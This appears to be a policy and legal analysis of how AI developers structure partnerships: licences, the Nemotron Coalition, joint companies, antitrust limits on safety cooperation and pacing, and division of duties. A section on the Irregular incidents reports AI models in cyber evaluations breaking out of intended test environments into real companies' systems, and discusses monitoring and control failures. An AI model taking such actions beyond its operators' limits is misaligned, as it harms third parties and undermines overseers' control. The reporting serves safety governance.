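On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the October terms, including the contractual definition of AGI, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plans to sell through Amazon would breach the Azure contract. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but never took legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. The companies' chief executives negotiated new terms to replace the October ones, and OpenAI announced them on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026).

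| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models, reportedly 20% | None |
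| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not stated |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the core of the deal as Microsoft giving up exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its sales. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so the panel can no longer affect them. OpenAI's April announcement mentioned neither the panel nor the terms for the research methods, and the panel may still matter for those methods.

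There is a reasonable case for a clause like the old one, because partners who sign today can't know what a model will be worth in five years, and a developer may not want to license something far more powerful than anything either side priced. But the trigger must be one both partners can check. They can use a date, an amount of revenue, the computing power used in training, or a score on a test named in advance, and they should agree who measures it. The April agreement relies on dates and a cap, which are easy to check, but the 2032 date applies equally to a slightly better chatbot and to a system that could replace most of Microsoft's staff.

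According to Infobae, the April terms were still in force in late October. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September, almost 11% of its total sales, though it did not say how much came from the revenue share and how much from cloud services. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its headline figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. Microsoft is reducing this dependence. It told investors that it was using OpenAI's technology to test products and cut costs while also selling its own MAI models to business customers. A few months later, it reported that its Maia 200 chip was running both Microsoft's and OpenAI's models and that it had made a separate deal with Mistral.

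Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, though its stake fell from about 27% to 24% in a year. Owning a stake probably made it easier for Microsoft to give up exclusivity, because it gets some of the profit when OpenAI sells through a competitor. A company with only a licence would lose from those sales.

### The Nemotron Coalition: contributors without a published vote

NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition, launched in March 2026 with eight other companies, is a consortium and comes closer to joint training than either licence. Mistral AI and NVIDIA train the shared base model on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's computing service. The other seven offer more specialised help. Cursor, which makes a code editor, provides test data and performance requirements from real use. LangChain works on getting agents to use tools reliably over long tasks, Black Forest Labs on images and video, and Sarvam on voice and a wider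 range of languages. Perplexity and Reflection AI contribute experience in building models, and Thinking Machines Lab collaborates on data.

The announcement gives neither a budget nor each member's share of the cost. SEMATECH charged its members a fixed percentage of sales, but members of the coalition "may contribute" data, tests, research and experts. NVIDIA provides the computing service, so it probably bears much of the cost of training, although it has not said so. It can afford this if free models lead more companies to buy its chips.

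NVIDIA has described no board, vote or procedure for settling disagreements. A notice at the end of the announcement leaves the release and timing of products to its "sole discretion" and excludes liability for delay, but companies routinely attach such notices. NVIDIA's role in the project is better evidence of its power. It runs the machines, helps build the base model and will use the result for its own Nemotron 4 product family. If Sarvam wanted more Indian-language data in the training mix and NVIDIA refused, Sarvam could complain or leave, but it has no published right to do anything else.

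Open release partly makes up for this. NVIDIA has promised to publish the model, and any member could then download it and develop it without permission, even after leaving the coalition. This is a stronger right than most licensees have, but it begins only at publication. Until then, a member that quits may leave with only its own contribution, and perhaps not all of that if its data has already been used in training. NVIDIA can't withdraw the model after release, so members need a say beforehand in whether it is safe to publish.

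Open release also weakens the reason to contribute, because a company could wait and get the same model without paying. Members can still influence what the model does well, which may be enough reason for some to contribute. Cursor, for example, gains if the next base model performs well on Cursor's test data, even if competitors can use the model too.

NVIDIA's announcement gave no release date, and the jointly built model's performance is still unknown. Even if the model performs well, it would be unclear whether the coalition was the reason, since NVIDIA and Mistral both build models outside the coalition.

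Contributors to a similar consortium could ask for three protections without turning it into a company: a vote on the main training data and on release, copies of the unfinished weights at agreed stages, and the right to withdraw their data before a fixed date. The copies matter most if one partner owns all the computers, because without them that partner can win any argument by slowing the work down, regardless of the voting rules.

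### The joint company and the price of chips

Leaving aside government-sponsored companies, there seems to be no public case of rival developers setting up a joint company to build a leading model. The $500 billion Stargate project is not an example, because it is a data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes it. The advantages and problems of a joint company for models must therefore be inferred from how joint companies usually work.

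The main advantage of a jointly owned company is that no partner has to accept a rival's ownership of the model weights. The company owns the weights and licenses them to each parent company on the same terms. The parent companies also commit their money at the start, which addresses the problem of partners who share results but leave the spending to one another.

Control depends on shareholdings, so the partners have to agree what each contribution is worth. Suppose one partner contributes computing time that it values at $6 billion, and the other contributes $4 billion in cash. The first gets 60% of the shares and, under simple majority voting, controls the company. But if the computing time cost $3 billion to provide, and the partners had valued it at cost, the first partner would get about 43% and the second would control the company. A partner that supplies computing time can therefore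 gain control by setting a high price for it. The other partners should have an outsider value the computing time, or require every owner's approval for major decisions such as the size of a training run or the release of a model.

Voting shares can also be a misleading measure of power. If three owners hold 45%, 45% and 10%, any two form a majority, so the smallest has as much voting power as each of the others. If two owners hold equal shares, each can block the other. Such a deadlock may be acceptable in a property company, but it is dangerous for a business that must decide within days whether to stop training a faulty model. The owners can give one named person the power to halt work immediately and require a joint vote to restart it.

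Joint companies often plan for an exit with a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. This encourages a fair offer, because the partner naming the price doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling. The clause works badly between a large company and a start-up, since the large company can name a low price if it knows the start-up can't afford to buy. Partners who share a model can instead close the joint company and each keep a copy of the weights. Neither loses the technology, but each then has a competitor with the same model, and neither can correct a safety fault in both copies.

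A joint company is also harder to change than a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract at least three times between the start of 2025 and April 2026, by SiliconANGLE's count, as OpenAI's need for computing power outgrew what Microsoft could supply. The owners of a joint company would have had to revalue shares and renegotiate voting rights each time. That may be one reason AI companies have preferred contracts, though competition law probably also discourages joint companies.

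### Matching the form to the partners

A licence is the natural choice when one firm already has a good model and another wants to use it. A consortium suits several companies with different skills that are willing to publish the result, or at least share it with every member. A joint company is worth the trouble only if the partners are similarly strong, need a very large investment over several years, and will not let any one partner own the model. Partners can also combine forms, as Microsoft did by holding both a licence and shares.

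| | Apple–Google | Microsoft–OpenAI, after April 2026 | Nemotron Coalition | Joint company (no known private case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Licence | Licence and minority shareholding | Consortium | Separate firm |
| Who pays | Apple, reportedly about $1 billion | OpenAI shares revenue and buys cloud services; Microsoft has invested | Members contribute; cost shares not published | Owners, in return for shares |
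| Who owns the weights | Google owns Gemini; ownership of Apple's models not disclosed | OpenAI | Not stated; NVIDIA has promised open release | The company |
| Who may use and alter them | Apple | OpenAI, and Microsoft through 2032 | Anyone, after release | The owners, under licence |
| Who decides | Google on Gemini, Apple on its own products | OpenAI on its models | No vote published; NVIDIA has most influence | The board |
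| What happens on exit | Not disclosed | Microsoft's licence has an end date | Former members can use the published model | A partner sells its shares, or each takes a copy |
| Main weakness | The licensee depends on the owner's plans | Earlier terms depended on AGI | Contributors may have no say before release | Deadlock, and disputes over what chips are worth |
| Conditions that favour the form | One partner has a finished model and the other has products and a fallback | The same, when the owner also needs capital | Complementary skills and a shared interest in an open model | Equal partners, large long-term costs and stable plans |

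## Staying within competition law

Competition law limits what the members of any partnership may agree on. In the United States and the European Union, rivals can usually do safety research together. But if they agree to release fewer models, or to release them later, they may break the law even if they all believe this makes people safer. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because a call about a dangerous flaw can quickly become a discussion of which company should delay its launch.

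### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts presume they are unreasonable whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means examining the facts and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

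Two companies cannot lawfully agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they do so to pay for safety research. They also cannot agree that one will stay out of consumer products and the other out of business software, even if the split would save them from duplicating work.

Output is the difficult category for AI, because a joint pause in development restricts what the companies produce. Felstead examines four versions of a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If developers sign a contract to pause whenever any of their models fails, a court could well treat it as an output restriction and condemn it automatically. They might do better to hire the same outside auditor separately,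 each promising to pause when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. Their output would still depend on one another's results, but with an independent auditor and objective tests they could at least argue for the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The argument for leniency in the auditor version relies partly on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football. The Supreme Court declined to apply the automatic rule because teams cannot play unless they agree on rules, though the college association still lost. The comparison seems weak because AI companies already sell models without agreeing on when to pause.

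Even under the rule of reason, courts do not accept every safety argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the danger. AI developers can still argue that a shared test benefits competition by giving customers a better product. They would have far more trouble arguing that the public is safer when they compete less, which is roughly what a pacing agreement assumes.

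The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs bring the most and can normally recover three times their losses, so companies still face legal risk even if the government is sympathetic.

### What a notified venture gains

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces that risk for joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after companies complained that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The Act covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, production, and the exchange of research information. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for such a venture. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, rather than three times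 that amount. For example, if a court found that an unlawful term in a notified research contract had cost ten million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the members would owe $120 million instead of $360 million.

The Act leaves several kinds of conduct outside its definition of a joint venture:

- exchanging information on costs, prices, sales or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need;
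- restricting how members market or supply products, apart from some arrangements for what the venture itself produces;
- restricting members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to stop someone misusing secrets or results from the venture;
- dividing a market with a competitor.

These activities are not automatically illegal, but the Act does not protect them. Two partners could forbid their engineers to take each other's training code back to their own companies. But if they forbade each other to train a separate base model, or capped its size, they would probably lose the Act's protection for that clause. SEMATECH's members did not have this problem because they could spend what they liked in their own laboratories.

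Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on red-teaming methods and the exchange of technical benchmarks, but not an agreed pause in development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the protection for such agreements as partial. The Act may not cover informal cooperation either, because it applies the rule of reason to people "making or performing a contract". It protects organisations that write voluntary standards through an open process, but does not extend that protection to the companies taking part, which matters for the standards body the leading developers are planning.

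### Asking the government first

Companies that want an answer before they act can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the planned conduct, and the department replies that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The department can still change its mind after a favourable letter, and the letter does not bind state attorneys general or customers. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

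In 2025, Felstead saw no legal obstacle to AI developers asking a competition enforcer whether they could proceed with their plans, but suggested that they might be afraid of describing those plans and still not getting a clear answer.

The agencies can also publish general guidance. In April 2014 they issued a joint policy statement saying that companies could share cyber-threat information with little antitrust risk if they did so properly. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical material, such as signs of an attack, patterns that identify known threats, and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, customers, output or business plans. Reports of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, fit the description of technical material well, but discussions of release dates do not.

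In broader guidelines from 2000, the agencies said they would not ordinarily challenge some collaborations. One of these "safety zones" covered partners with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers. A project between OpenAI and Anthropic alone might have met the research condition, since Google, SpaceX and Meta also build advanced models, but a project including all of the largest developers would not. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

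### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only restrictions that are indispensable to those gains, and leaves substantial competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide sales if they are wrong.

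Regulation 2023/1066, the block exemption for research and development, spares partners this assessment if their agreement meets set conditions. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Commission reasons that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Competitors qualify only if they together hold at most 25% of the market for the products or technologies their research could improve or replace. As a rule, every partner must also have full access to the final results. If the partners use the results jointly, the exemption can last for seven years after the first sale.

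The whole agreement loses the exemption if it bars partners from doing separate research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends. With certain exceptions, it also loses the exemption if it fixes prices, limits output or sales, or keeps partners away from particular territories or customers. Two other terms lose the exemption without affecting the rest of the agreement. One is a ban on challenging a partner's relevant intellectual property after the research ends. The other is a ban on licensing outsiders to make the product when the partners do not plan to use the results themselves.

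The European exemption allows partners in a joint project to agree not to do separate research in the same field while the project is running. The American Act protects such an agreement only if it is reasonably needed to prevent misuse of secrets or results. Partners that operate in both places should therefore draft their agreement to meet the American rule.

If the market is for advanced general-purpose models, the leading developers' combined share would probably exceed 25%, and they would have to show that their project met the four conditions in Article 101. NVIDIA and Mistral may find the exemption easier to use for their shared base model, since neither leads that market and NVIDIA has promised to publish the result.

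The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September 2026 that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how Europe could support efforts to "pace the frontier" (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). Companies would be unwise to treat her invitation as permission, because a meeting with the Commission does not suspend Article 101.

### The waiver dispute

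The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible. He wrote that the government need not take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of common federal safety requirements. But according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

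They may both have been right, but about different activities. Companies can share tests and accident reports under existing law, while an agreement on the speed of development is much riskier. The requests also seem to have grown well beyond a waiver for conversations. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

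Mondaq collects responses from four current and former antitrust officials. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use the two together to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and unvetted products and have no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that they need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not prohibit it.

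Stanley Woodward, who is temporarily heading the Antitrust Division, also thought the existing law was adequate. He said any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting" and pointed to the 2014 cyber-threat statement as a possible model. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the division has had no head of its own since the end of June and that, as of late November, the Senate had not voted on the nominee, Adam Candeub. A company relying on Woodward's assurances should get them in writing, and even then his successor could take a different view.

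Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but favoured guidance, including prompt replies to requests for business review letters. One objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, arguing that the engineers' case is an obstacle, that agencies lack the expertise, and that they would then face demands to weigh other social goals too. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

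The federal government seems to have issued no guidance on safety cooperation between AI companies by early December. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors should judge a company's own controls over its AI.

The officials make a good case that technical safety work needs no exemption from competition law. But they cannot promise that nobody will sue, and a company may spend years in court before a judge rules that its cooperation was lawful.

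### The class action

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

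The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous and do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes their complaint that the collective plan is a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They argue that competitors cannot "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a position close to the Supreme Court's in the engineers' case.

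None of the defendants immediately answered press enquiries about these claims, and the only defence reported so far is procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Coverage up to that date mentions no ruling on whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

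To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed on something. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough, since companies often watch and follow one another. Same-day endorsements of a "coordinated" plan are better evidence, but the companies can point out that the September statements were vague and that new releases soon followed.

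Federal appeals courts have recently reached different results in similar cases about pricing software. In July 2026, one court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through software that used their current, non-public data, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court hearing the AI case, upheld the dismissal of a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels.

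The plaintiffs must also prove that they lost something, which is difficult when the alleged loss is a better model that was never built. Legal 500 describes a case in which consumers said Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Skadden reports that Michigan lost a similar argument against oil companies, which it accused of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. The court found most of the harms too indirect and rejected the state's theory of reduced innovation. The AI subscribers are in a better position than Michigan because they buy directly from the defendants and complain about recent events, but they must still show which improvement was delayed and that an agreement caused the delay.

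Even a weak case can burden the defendants if it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents. These could include notes from the private safety talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were holding in September. Companies in such talks should write their agendas and minutes assuming that a court may read them.

### Proposals for reform

Felstead proposes some changes for Congress and others that the agencies could make alone. Congress could amend the research Act to protect pauses that reduce a demonstrated risk. The companies would have to agree on each pause through a transparent process, limit its length and allow for review. A narrow list of triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, would make the exception harder to abuse.

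Congress could also copy its 2015 cybersecurity law, which exempted exchanges of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an AI version, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would protect companies that share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead favours this proposal because AI developers may need to warn one another as quickly as security teams do. However, the draft would need to define "assistance" clearly, or companies might claim that promising to delay a launch counted as assisting a rival.

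Without waiting for Congress, the agencies could publish new collaboration guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or a policy statement like the one from 2014. They could also encourage developers to apply for a business review letter. Guidance is quicker to write and correct than a statute. It doesn't bind courts in private lawsuits, though judges may find it persuasive.

The main objection to an exemption is that it would entrench the leading companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. A member of the Chamber of Commerce panel recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition.

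The strength of this objection depends on what the exemption covers. If it only allowed the leaders to slow down together, smaller developers might catch up. If new regulation also made it hard for smaller developers to advance, the leaders could slow down and keep their positions, which is why Ferguson worries about combining regulation with an exemption. An exemption for reporting jailbreaks gives the leaders much less power, provided that every developer can receive the reports. The evidence so far supports guidance on technical exchanges. A legal requirement to pause would be safer than an exemption for an agreed pause, because officials rather than competitors would set the terms.

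### Sorting eight exchanges

The table lists eight things that two leading developers cooperating on safety might exchange or agree on, from the least risky under American law to the most. The ratings are judgements, since courts look at the facts of each arrangement, but they follow the distinction in Mondaq between technical safety information and decisions about products or output.

| Exchange or agreement | Risk | Why | Safeguards |
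|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a new jailbreak | Low | It resembles cyber-threat information | Describe only the attack and the repair, and tell every affected developer |
| Method for testing a danger | Low | It improves testing and reveals no business plans | Offer it to outsiders, and let each company decide whether to use it |
| Report of a safety incident | Low to medium | It may identify customers or unreleased products | Have safety staff write it and a neutral intermediary remove commercial details |
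| Computing time for joint safety tests | Medium | It may reveal costs and spare capacity | Fix the amount by contract, restrict it to the tests, and send cost data only to an intermediary |
| Common safeguard requirement | Medium, or high if it shuts out rivals | It may raise smaller companies' costs or limit product design | Open membership, publish the reasons, allow appeals, and let companies meet the goal in different ways |
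| Test results for an unreleased model | Medium to high | They may reveal what a rival will sell and when | Use separate staff with no role in products or pricing, and report only safety faults |
| Planned release date | High | Rivals can use it to coordinate their launches | Do not exchange it; each company decides alone |
| Agreed cap on training | Very high | It directly limits development and may be illegal automatically | Do not agree on it privately; ask for a law, or set a cap independently |

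Using separate staff for testing helps because a tester who never works on products has less chance to use a rival's secrets. But experienced testers may still be able to guess a launch date from how finished a model seems. OpenAI and Anthropic's proposed cross-testing deal could have avoided much of this problem because it covered only models already on sale. Fladgate reports that each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

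A neutral intermediary can remove sensitive details before passing a report on, but an illegal exchange is still illegal if it goes through someone else. The casino-hotels allegedly coordinated through a software supplier, and food companies are suing sugar refiners for allegedly sharing non-public prices through a market analyst. The contract should therefore list what the intermediary may pass on, and exclude release plans and prices.

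Open membership partly addresses the concern about entrenchment. A small developer should be able to receive a jailbreak report without paying a large fee or accepting the group's other rules. If information is too dangerous to share widely, as with certain biological tests, the group can require good security from everyone who receives it and apply the same requirement to its founders.

Independent decisions matter most when a warning might delay a product. Suppose one developer finds a jailbreak that works on its unreleased model and probably on its rival's current one. Its safety staff can send the rival a description of the attack and a suggested fix. Its managers then decide, without consulting the rival, whether to postpone their own launch, and record their reasons. If they choose to wait, they can announce the delay publicly, but they should not tell the rival beforehand or ask whether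 it will wait too.

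## Dividing the work, the access and the liability

A partnership that competition law allows can still go wrong if each company assumes the other is doing a job and neither does it. This happens most easily when one partner hands its work to the next. Suppose Firm A and Firm B build a model together. Firm A owns the data centre, runs pre-training and keeps the weights. Firm B supplies most of the data, does the post-training and sells products based on the model. They hire an outside tester to look for dangerous abilities before release.

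The table assigns each duty to one party, usually the one that would see a fault first and could stop the work. These assignments are judgements, and firms with different strengths would fill in the third column differently.

| Stage | Duty | Best holder | Gap if each assumes another has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Check the rights to each dataset and remove hazardous material | The firm that supplies the dataset | Neither firm knows where a passage came from, and it is too late to take it out after training |
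| Pre-training | Record the computing power used, and stop a faulty run | A | B cannot tell which legal duties its own training will trigger |
| Storing the weights | Approve and log every copy | A | Copies stay on B's machines after the work ends |
| Post-training | Test the base model for dangerous knowledge, then build safeguards | B | A relies on B's safeguards while B relies on A's filtering |
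| Test design | Write down the targets, the limits and whether the model may use the internet | B, with the tester's signature | The model's instructions do not match the machines it runs on |
| Test isolation | Try to reach the internet from the test machines before each run | Tester | The model reaches real systems |
| Test monitoring | Watch the runs live, with authority to stop them | Tester, with copies of the logs to B | Nobody reads the logs until an outsider complains |
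| Repair | Fix the faults and order a retest | B | Managers take the tester's report as clearance, though nobody fixed anything |
| Release | Sign the decision and answer to EU regulators | A | Customers get a model that no company is ready to answer for |
| Use | Watch for misuse and pass reports to A | The firm that serves the customer | B hears the complaint, but A has the legal deadline |
| Withdrawal | Repair or retire every copy | A, using its log | A faulty version stays in use |

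The gap in post-training is probably the hardest to notice. Company A may leave chemistry texts in the data because it expects Company B to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. B may do only light refusal training because it expects A to have filtered the data. Each decision is reasonable on its own. B can close the gap by testing the base model the day it arrives and sending A the results.

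A second firm can check the holder's work, but it has to run its own test. If it only reads the tester's statement that the machines are offline, it will repeat any mistake the tester made.

### The Irregular incidents

The three testing rows are based on a real failure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all hired Irregular to measure how well their models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a fictional company's network, but some broke into real companies' systems. Google dates its three incidents to May 2026, and Anthropic dates its earliest to April.

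The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one scenario, Irregular had chosen a name for the fictional target that matched a real domain. Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic accepts that either company could have caught it by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, or reading the records of the runs more thoroughly.

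The companies describe the cause differently. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with Irregular, while OpenAI (2026) calls it a misconfiguration of the testing environment. Irregular, the contractor, accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left internet access on unintentionally, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If the source is right, each company may have correctly followed its own understanding of the test.

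Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three separate scenarios. The difference affects the remedy, because a better check on fictional names would have prevented only some of the incidents, while a check on the connection would probably have prevented them all.

Anthropic noticed the problem first, but only because of a separate incident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found its three incidents, and on 27 July it told Irregular and the organisations concerned. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Anthropic's review had exposed a fault in tests that Irregular also ran for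 three of Anthropic's competitors.

The incidents were very rare, which helps explain the delay. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, so someone reading 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular adds that the trouble usually came after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software helps little because it flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. Testing the connection before the run would have taken much less work than searching the records afterwards.

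Live monitoring does help, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that July, during a test in which it had deliberately left internet access on without telling the models how they could use it. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI, whereas the fault at Irregular lasted for months.

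The four developers disclosed their incidents separately. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta made a statement on 5 August, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. It said it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public mistook one supplier's fault for a series of separate breakouts. That criticism is fair, and a shared contract could prevent a repeat by naming one company to announce faults that affect several clients.

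Irregular disabled the affected test and promised to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with the client in writing, recheck fictional names before each run, review more of the models' actions by hand, and arrange in advance how to share records after an incident. But it gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the changes, and a critic quoted by The Record said that an outsider could not verify any of it. Anthropic said it would monitor its tests continuously and plan its own repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible after an accident, but partners can't divide work on that basis beforehand, because each of them would have to do all of it.

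AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests.

Two weeks later, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, a company should start a test only after assessing the risks and satisfying its leadership, and should design its controls expecting that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant action that its "operator" did not instruct, breaching the operator's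 limits. In the Irregular tests, the developer instructed the model and the contractor ran the machines, so either could have been the operator. Partners should settle in the contract which of them is the operator and whose leadership has to be satisfied before a run.

### Who answers in law

In the European Union, the provider of a general-purpose model is responsible for it. The provider is the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that July on how this applies when several companies are involved. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider of a model developed for a consortium is typically the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. In the example above, A would probably be the provider. NVIDIA, as organiser and publisher, would probably be the provider of the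 Nemotron Coalition's base model.

If B takes a copy of the model and trains it further for its own products, the Commission treats B as the provider of a new model once that training uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3×10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic), the threshold is 10²⁵.

| B's additional training | Share of the original | If B knows the original figure | If B does not know it and cannot estimate it |
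|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10²⁴ operations | 20% | Below the line | Above the line |
| 1.2×10²⁵ operations | 40% | Above the line | Above the line |

The last column follows from a fallback rule that Freshfields describes. If the original is a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models), a company that can neither find out nor estimate the original's figure must use one-third of 10²⁵, about 3.3×10²⁴. B could therefore take on a provider's duties only because A kept its figure secret, so the partnership agreement should require A to disclose it.

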